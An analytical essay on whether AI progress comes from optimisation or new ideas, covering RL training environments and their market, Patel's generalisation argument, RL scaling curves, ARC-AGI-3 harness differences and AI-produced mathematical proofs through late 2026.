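The Transformer is the best historical evidence for the view that progress depends on rare, large ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the future may be similar, with new designs mattering more than refinements. But their comparison starts from the LSTM, and McGrew could accept all their figures, because he counts the Transformer among the fundamental concepts that researchers have already found. His claim is about what remains, and the years since 2018 are more relevant to that. Most of the measured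 gains in those years came from better data and moderate changes to a broadly unchanged design.

That record fits the view that optimisation is enough, at least for now. A gain of 1.6-fold a year compounds to about tenfold in five years without any new paradigm. The Chinchilla correction was also optimisation, since it only changed the ratio of model size to training data. Still, gains of this kind may run out. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting more carefully can yield only limited gains.

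Growing compute contributed to both of the largest gains, which supports the view that compute sets the pace. If training runs had stayed small, the Transformer would have saved far less, and nobody would have had much reason to correct Kaplan's rule. Forethought argues that scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, and researchers could hardly miss it. This weakens the case for expecting a long wait for the next large idea, provided compute keeps growing and someone tries the idea.

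None of these measurements covers the gains from reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues, the speedrun, and the tests by Patel and Han all cover only pre-training, and Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before o1. According to Epoch AI, Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Ho also notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Methods whose advantage depends on scale can't easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better data probably explains more of it.

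## Whether more data and graded tasks produce general ability

Laboratories used to improve their training data by filtering web text better. They now also pay specialists to write material, and use environments in which models can practise particular jobs. If this practice also improves models at jobs they weren't trained on, optimisation may be enough to reach general ability. Otherwise, laboratories will have to pay to train a very large number of skills separately.

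### From web text to training environments

Early language models easily gained broad ability because the public web covers almost every subject. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in his newsletter, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng writes that laboratories have now used nearly all of that data. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers now have to find or generate data for that field, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

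OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, some at AI laboratories and some at start-ups that build training environments. They report that laboratories have since moved on to office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that copies like this cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

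| What a laboratory pays for | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize, quoted by Barber and Denain |

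Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Training on a task can cost more than buying it, so a bad task wastes expensive compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* therefore predicts that laboratories will turn from cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months on their tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it would profit if this happened.

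Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others from start-ups or from older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists on contract, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of that came from AI model developers, and roughly two thirds went to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information, which took them from a financial document. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), and by November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion (CNA, 2026, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*). Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, puts Handshake's annual revenue above $1 billion and that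 of another supplier, Micro1, at $500 million, before either pays its contractors.

Laboratories' spending on environments alone is less clear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and that laboratories' total spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic's spending grew by that much, it would still be under $500 million.

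Either figure is small next to the cost of chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A billion dollars a year would be about 2.5% of that rate. So even if laboratories have to buy skills one at a time, they can afford a great many before cost becomes a serious limit. Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* projects that laboratories will be spending over $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

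The growth of this market is ambiguous evidence about how well models generalise. In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but even if he is right, laboratories might be buying more because models generalise badly and need separate training for each skill, or because each purchase improves so many skills that it is good value.

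### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel takes the first interpretation. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that she thought AI would struggle with one part of her work, which is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook deep learning problem and that they could easily train a model to do it.

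Patel thinks the researcher missed that human workers are valuable because they can learn from a colleague's explanation, without anyone building a training loop for them. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a model trained on one laboratory's slides would solve a very small problem, and somebody would have to build another training loop for each of the biologist's other tasks. Patel estimates that people do a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and these differ between people and from one day to the next.

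At the prices above, a hundred graded tasks based on one laboratory's slides would cost $20,000 to $200,000 to write and about $240,000 in compute. An ordinary image classifier would need only labelled slides and would be far cheaper. But someone would still have to collect and label the slides, then train and check the classifier, which would do only a small part of one person's job.

Patel therefore finds it odd to expect AGI within a few years and also be enthusiastic about buying all this practice. If models will soon be able to learn on the job, he argues, laboratories have little reason to teach them in advance to use Excel or a particular web browser, because they could pick it up as people do. If they won't, AGI isn't close, because no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one occupation.

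He sees the same problem in robotics. With very little training, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, which suggests the hardware is good enough. But no system learns as quickly as the human operators do, so companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

One reply he considers is that laboratories need these methods only to build an automated AI researcher, which can then discover how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so the laboratories must expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Another reply is that teaching a skill once, during training,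 is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The inference from laboratories' behaviour is the weakest part of the argument. A company might teach its model to make slides because customers will pay for it this year, whatever it expects of the next generation. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which a model learns spreadsheets during training and then picks up a company's habits from a few weeks of use. Patel expects something similar. He predicted that laboratories would release a partial form of continual learning in 2026 and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Training skills in advance would remain useful throughout that period. His argument is stronger against the claim that laboratories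 can reach AGI by lengthening the list of skills.

### Whether variety can teach a model to learn

A commenter on a longer version of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* questioned the assumption that practice teaches only the skills practised. The commenter suggested that training in enough different environments might give models a general ability to act, much as pre-training gave them common-sense knowledge of the world. The resulting agents could work out what to do in unfamiliar situations and keep notes in files, which would serve as long-term memory without changes to their weights. In the biologist's laboratory, such an agent might study twenty slides that she had labelled, write down how she tells the cells apart, and consult the notes the next day.

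Amodei argues the same way from GPT-1 and GPT-2, where general skills appeared once the training text was broad enough. But laboratories got the variety of the web almost for free, including subjects that no developer would have thought to include. At $200 to $2,000 each, a billion dollars buys 500,000 to 5 million graded tasks, and these are less varied than their number suggests, because hundreds may use the same copy of Excel. They are also skewed towards work that somebody could grade. Nobody knows how many kinds of task would be enough to produce general ability.

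Developers can at least choose tasks with transfer in mind. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on shared skills rather than be unrelated exercises. A start-up founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. These are impressions from people in the industry, but they suggest that some buyers pay attention to transfer.

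The commenter also suggested considering a population of agents instead of a single one. Even if an AI system needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies at work could collect that data, notice which skills they lack, build the environments and train on them. As a group, they might learn new jobs faster than people do. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also wouldn't work for the biologist's slides if only one laboratory prepares them that way, unless what the copies learned elsewhere carried over.

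Ng accepts most of Patel's description but draws a different conclusion about progress. Like Sutskever, he thinks people generalise far better than models, and from far less practice. He suggests that people may represent what they see better, or may benefit from continual feedback, but thinks much of the explanation is unknown. He dismisses the idea of AGI within a few years as hype, but expects piecemeal improvement, together with models' limited generalisation, to keep progress rapid even without a breakthrough. If he is right, test scores and revenue could rise quickly for years without showing whether models were getting closer to learning as people do.

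### What more reinforcement learning buys

Patel also thinks that people wrongly expect reinforcement learning to scale as smoothly as pre-training did. He cites a calculation by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, based on charts published by OpenAI. In the chart for o1, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, from about 33% to 66%. Using a hundred times more computation while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improved the score by about half as much as a tenfold increase in computation while answering. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 was consistent with this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

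Ord then compared this with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pre-training compute than the one before. According to two earlier estimates, matching the gain from one of these generations takes about a thousand times more computation while the model is answering. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, six instead of three, so it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

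The early increases took little extra compute because of the overhang that McGrew described. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two used equal amounts of compute for Grok 4.

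Critics pointed out that much of this calculation depends on reading charts. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis for o1, and the Grok chart had no numbers at all. The conversion into GPT generations multiplies one rough estimate by another, and the scores come from a single contest. Others objected that the calculation assumes a fixed method, while laboratories have strong reasons to look for more efficient ones and keep them secret. Ho's observation that models improved for a year without much growth in training compute supports this objection. The calculation may be roughly right about the resources needed to repeat what OpenAI did for o1 and o3, but still poorly predict what laboratories will do next.

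Patel wrote that there was no well-fitted public trend for reinforcement learning. Two months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published one for models much smaller than those at the frontier. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights, and trained it on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and had the model attempt each of these 16 times at regular intervals. The average success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

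R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value they measured for their best recipe, the model has 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. After that, more compute on the same problems is nearly useless.

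Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, continued the run to 100,000, and found that the later scores fell close to the prediction. They built their recipe, ScaleRL, by combining existing methods, which makes it a good example of optimisation. Its ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the other recipes they compared.

The ceiling depends on the method. In one of the earlier recipes, calculating the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, although removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, but slowed progress at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the benefits of pre-training a bigger model seem to persist through reinforcement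 learning.

Amodei's log-linear formula could describe the middle of such a curve. The main difference is that the curve has a ceiling, which Khatri and colleagues fitted for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A laboratory whose scores have flattened can start a new curve by adding different tasks or using a better pretrained model. That is encouraging if practice on the old tasks gives the model a head start on the new ones. Otherwise, the laboratory has to repeat the full amount of training.

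### New abilities or more reliable ones

Another question is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

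According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that standard reinforcement learning often raised a model's score on a single attempt without increasing the range of problems it could solve given many attempts, and sometimes reduced that range. This is probably because there is no basis for adjusting the weights when every attempt at a problem fails, so the model doesn't improve on the problems it most needs to learn.

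Other researchers found that longer training did extend what a model can do. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already do some of the time, and the model can then combine them into chains of reasoning that it never produced before.

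Making each step more reliable can greatly raise a model's success rate on long problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. Both sides can describe this improvement accurately, one as a new ability and the other as greater reliability at old ones.

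Curricula address the problem of a model having too few successes to learn from. A curriculum is a planned sequence of tasks, usually from easier to harder, and the 2026 paper argues that training on one can take a model beyond what its base model could solve. Environment builders already follow a similar principle. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a smooth range of difficulty, because tasks that a model always fails can become learnable after it has trained on easier ones.

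*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) compares several of the explanations on hard competition problems. It alters how a base model generates answers and checks whether this reproduces the gains of a model trained from it by reinforcement learning. Its full title describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This is a middle position, in which the base model could write most of a solution itself, but the few choices it wouldn't make may determine whether the solution works. The experiment covers one trained model and one kind of problem, so other models may behave differently.

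In practice, a model's reliability may matter as much as the range of problems it can solve. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program can often do that in mathematics and coding, where Wei's verifier's law applies best. The biologist would have to check 256 sets of labels herself, so better accuracy on the first attempt would amount to a new ability for her.

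### Transfer outside the training set

Most of this evidence comes from tests that closely resemble the training tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the 1,000 held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The model also improved on AIME problems from outside that collection, which is evidence of transfer, but only within mathematics. In another run, they trained a model on mathematics and code together and its scores rose on both, but this doesn't show that training on either one helped with the other.

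Khatri and colleagues found that when they used fewer problems in each update, scores on held-out problems from the same source as the training data kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled. A laboratory that judged training only by the held-out problems could think its model was becoming more capable in general when it was only getting better at one collection of problems. Using more problems in each update avoided the stall, and longer answers, fewer cut-off attempts and larger models also seemed to help with transfer. The two kinds of score were correlated overall, but Khatri and colleagues left a full study of generalisation to others.

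Answering Patel would require a test across different kinds of work. A laboratory could train one model on ten occupations and another on a thousand, leave microscopy out of both, and count how many labelled slides each then needed to match the biologist. Both models would need the same total number of tasks and the same training compute, so that any difference came from the variety of occupations. If the second model needed far fewer slides, practice would have made it better at learning new skills, as the commenter hoped. If both needed about the same number, laboratories would have to keep adding skills separately.

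## What happened to problems once called fundamental

Until a laboratory runs that comparison, the best evidence about what known methods can overcome is what happened to problems that researchers once considered open. In 2006 Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed nine such problems in machine learning. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, judges that four are now solved, in the loose sense that practical systems now exist where none worked in 2006.

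Two of the four problems were whether unlabelled data could help a system that learns from labelled examples, and how learning one task could help with related ones. Pre-training addressed both, because a model that has learned from ordinary text needs far fewer labelled examples for a new task. The third was whether machine perception would merge with machine learning, as it has in models that handle images and sound. The fourth was how to mine data while keeping it private, which researchers addressed with separate techniques to which scale contributed little.

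The one problem Leech counts as plainly unsolved is how to build a never-ending learner, which is much the same as what people now call continual learning. He sees minor progress on how a learner should choose its own training data and on using machine learning to explain human learning. He sees slightly more progress on designing programming languages with learning built in and on knowing which learning algorithm to use when, though choosing an algorithm matters less now that the Transformer is dominant.

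Both sides can cite this record, because pre-training on raw text needed new ideas and scale then made it far more useful. The loose standard also hides a disagreement about transfer between tasks. Models now reuse what they learned in pre-training for almost everything they do, but Patel compares them with a new employee rather than with the systems of 2006, so poor transfer is still his main complaint.

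By 2025 sceptics had a newer list of obstacles: abstract reasoning, sample efficiency, reliability, long-range planning, learning from video, and continual learning again.

### Abstract reasoning and ARC-AGI

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Every model failed completely once the puzzles became complex enough. According to Digi.no's *Apple-studie hevder at KI-modeller ikke kan tenke*, Gary Marcus wrote that the study all but destroyed the idea that such models reason reliably.

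But Digi.no points out that long solutions may not fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Moving n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs and over a million for 20. A model could understand the method and still run out of room to write out the moves. When others repeated the test, Claude sometimes explained the method and declined to list every move.

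ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a better test because its puzzles are short but unfamiliar. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models scored below 10% on version 2 when it came out in March 2025, and the best exceeded 70% within a year.

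Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of games. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The best model at release scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts.

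| Model and reasoning setting | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they still fit. Under the Standard harness, Astra may have to work out again anything it left out of its notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on runs where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, which is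 consistent with Astra having less to work out again.

The weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap comes from the difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies no hints about the games, so Astra could already infer the rules of nearly all of them, and poor memory was holding its score down. But the gap doesn't measure how much better Astra is than earlier models. The fair comparison for that is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which both came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

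OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness was unfair to Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, so the model probably accounts for most of the later rise, if OpenAI's tests were comparable with ARC Prize's. A claim from Strands Agents, which makes agent software, suggests that the harness can matter more. The company says that Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, reached 99.95% with its harness. Nobody has verified this independently, and the company has a product to promote.

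Better memory management is engineering with known methods. OpenAI hasn't explained what made Astra itself so much better than Sol, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale, from practice on similar tasks, or from an unpublished idea.

### Sample efficiency

Sceptics liked to cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. By contrast, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

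AlphaStar learned through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas Astra worked out the games with its weights fixed, using what it already knew from training. In small games with definite rules, this second kind of learning now takes no more moves than a person needs. That is real progress on something sceptics said language models couldn't do, and it weakens LeCun's complaint that such models can't form a picture of how an unfamiliar world works.

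Training a frontier model still takes trillions of tokens, however, and nobody has shown that it can be done with as little data as a person needs to learn. The ARC games are also simpler than learning to drive, the case Sutskever cares about. A learner driver has to handle rain, pedestrians and other people's mistakes, while an ARC game's few rules fit on a page of notes.

### Mathematics

The change in mathematics was even faster. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that GPT-5 had found answers in published papers he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Investor.bg's *Най-новият "пробив" на OpenAI се оказа отрезвяващ провал* relays a Bloomberg column that took the episode as a reminder that language models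 mostly pretend to reason, and suggested that real breakthroughs would need other approaches.

Seven months later, an OpenAI language model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added proof-search software. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited.

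In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question, according to the company, had seen no progress for at least ten years. Henry Yuen had left one of them open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls that he tried GPT-5.5 on it a month before and got little. The new proof built on his paper and overcame the limits of his strategy. But earlier models may have been able to solve some of the ten. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays reports that two earlier models also proved one of the results once somebody tried them on it. Part of the sudden progress therefore came from people trying models on problems they had assumed were too hard.

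In the same period, AI systems came close to solving all of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with checkable answers. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different versions of the set, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may be due to the corrections, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

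### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains it with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting obeys every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods need fewer, but ETH holds that there is some fixed ε above zero for which no method can get below

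2^(εn)

steps in the worst case. The new algorithms, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the bound, take

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O hides a constant. The exponent is now a shrinking fraction of n. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the fraction is a half when n is 2^256, and a sixteenth when n is 2^65,536. It eventually falls below any fixed ε, which is all that a disproof requires.

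It falls far too slowly to be useful. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) cites outside estimates that the checked version of OpenAI's algorithm is faster only beyond about 10^2,389 switches. For Anthropic's algorithm, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the estimate from 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

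Both laboratories wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers reran the checks with independent software. Neither laboratory had formally connected its own model of a computer to the standard one, but outside researchers did so in early November. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising the human review, and Alkan reports that they had posted no verdict by 7 November. They still had to agree that the formal statement matches the textbook one and to check the faster of OpenAI's two bounds. The slower bound, which Lean has confirmed, is enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

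Specialists have started to move on without the verdict. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis, while Brunner and colleagues treat it as false. They show that many of the results that depended on it still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

### New ideas or recombination

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the Lean version of the proof, which is 17.4 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several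 independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept an invalid argument.

These results bear on the claim that language models can only rearrange what people have written. Alpöge says that he guided the work to a promising simplified setting, combining two ideas, and that Claude then "began to leave me in awe". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the answers to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reaction to OpenAI's proof, that it used a "completely new bizarre code" and was horribly written.

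Other proofs look more like recombinations of known techniques. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end with diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book, after highly nontrivial preparation. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), whose proofs also came from AI, suggests that such combinations had eluded people and may be easier to find with AI. A new combination can still provide what a field was missing. Clark's remark in May that no AI system had surpassed Move 37 looks out of date.

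None of this shows that the models needed a new learning method. The two laboratories announced matching results on ETH and on VP and VNP within hours of each other, and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both found their ETH proofs on the same day, 16 October. The timing is easier to explain if both were improving broadly similar methods than if one had a secret breakthrough. Amodei and Wei would predict this for mathematics, where a computer can check the work. In thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, similarly concludes that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test.

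### Published tests and fresh problems

Sceptics can reply that rising benchmark scores may only reflect the hill climbing that Lambert described, with practice tasks made to resemble the test. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private, so models can't memorise them. One prize-winning entrant in its competition for outside developers found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones (ARC Prize, 2026). But a laboratory can still build hundreds of similar games for practice. Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn new games of this kind, but weaker evidence about its other abilities.

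Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, since a laboratory can't train on an answer that nobody has. But laboratories choose which successes to announce and rarely say how many problems they tried, so the solved ones may just be those that happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis is the best counterexample, because people had named it in advance as the hard case. According to thezvi, forecasters a week earlier still expected a solution in 2035.

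Results are mixed on unpublished research questions, which are also fresh. *AI as Normal Technology* tested agents on two such questions, and the original authors rejected the resulting papers. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians tried another approach, called First Proof, using questions from their own unpublished research. Anthropic (2026), discussing First Proof, suggested that evaluation would have to move from solving problems to deciding which ones to solve. The autumn results provide little evidence about that second ability, because people had chosen nearly all the famous problems decades before.

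### Reliability, long plans and video

Sceptics argued that each improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, is harder than the last, and that jobs such as driving need the later ones. In mathematics, researchers got around this with Lean, a proof checker. If only one proof in a hundred is correct and Lean rejects the other 99, everything that reaches the reader is correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but that several without one had been wrong enough to withdraw. The models still make serious mistakes, but the engineering around them catches those mistakes where a strict checker exists.

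Even then, someone has to make sure that the right thing is being checked. OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, but Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

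The trend is less steady outside mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, a November successor, provided the main ideas for a fast algorithm that computer scientists had wanted for decades, as its human co-authors acknowledge. Yet thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it smarter than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a model can gain ability without becoming more dependable.

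Long-range planning has improved more clearly. The sceptics had in mind tasks that contain other tasks, such as making a sandwich, which includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, a game that takes people dozens of hours. Alpöge says his work with Claude produced over 250,000 pages, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. As far as the companies have disclosed, nobody built the kind of separate planning system that sceptics thought necessary. Ordinary models wrote out their plans and used harnesses to keep track of them. Alpöge still chose the direction, so his project is only weak evidence that a model can plan for months alone.

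Learning from video has changed least. Sceptics argued that video lacks a convenient unit to predict, like the tokens in text. LeCun's summaries are one proposed substitute, but they have yet to produce a system as generally capable as a language model. Results on the ARC games aren't evidence of progress on this problem, because a model can play them without seeing any images, as Strands Agents says its model did.

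### Continual learning

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Whether he was right depends on which of the several ways to give a model a memory count as learning.

The simplest method is a longer context window, which lets the model see more of the earlier conversation. Amodei has suggested that this alone might bring many of the benefits. Another is to save notes in a file and reread them, as the Standard harness does. Preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, which OpenAI now offers to developers, go further because the model doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

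A lasting change to the model would mean updating its weights as it gains experience. Updating the weights, rather than relying on notes, matters most for skills that are hard to put into words. A model can follow the biologist's notes on telling cells apart, but much of her skill may be visual judgement that she can't describe. Notes won't capture that, though labelled examples might capture some of it.

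By early December 2026, laboratories had used engineering to make the first kind of memory work very well, as Astra's 99.9% shows. There is much less public evidence for the second kind, and the closest is the August rumour about SSI's first model. Douglas has a fair case if "satisfying" means that an agent can keep track of a long project, but laboratories haven't shown anything that fulfils his forecast if it means that a model gets better at a job over six months as an employee does.

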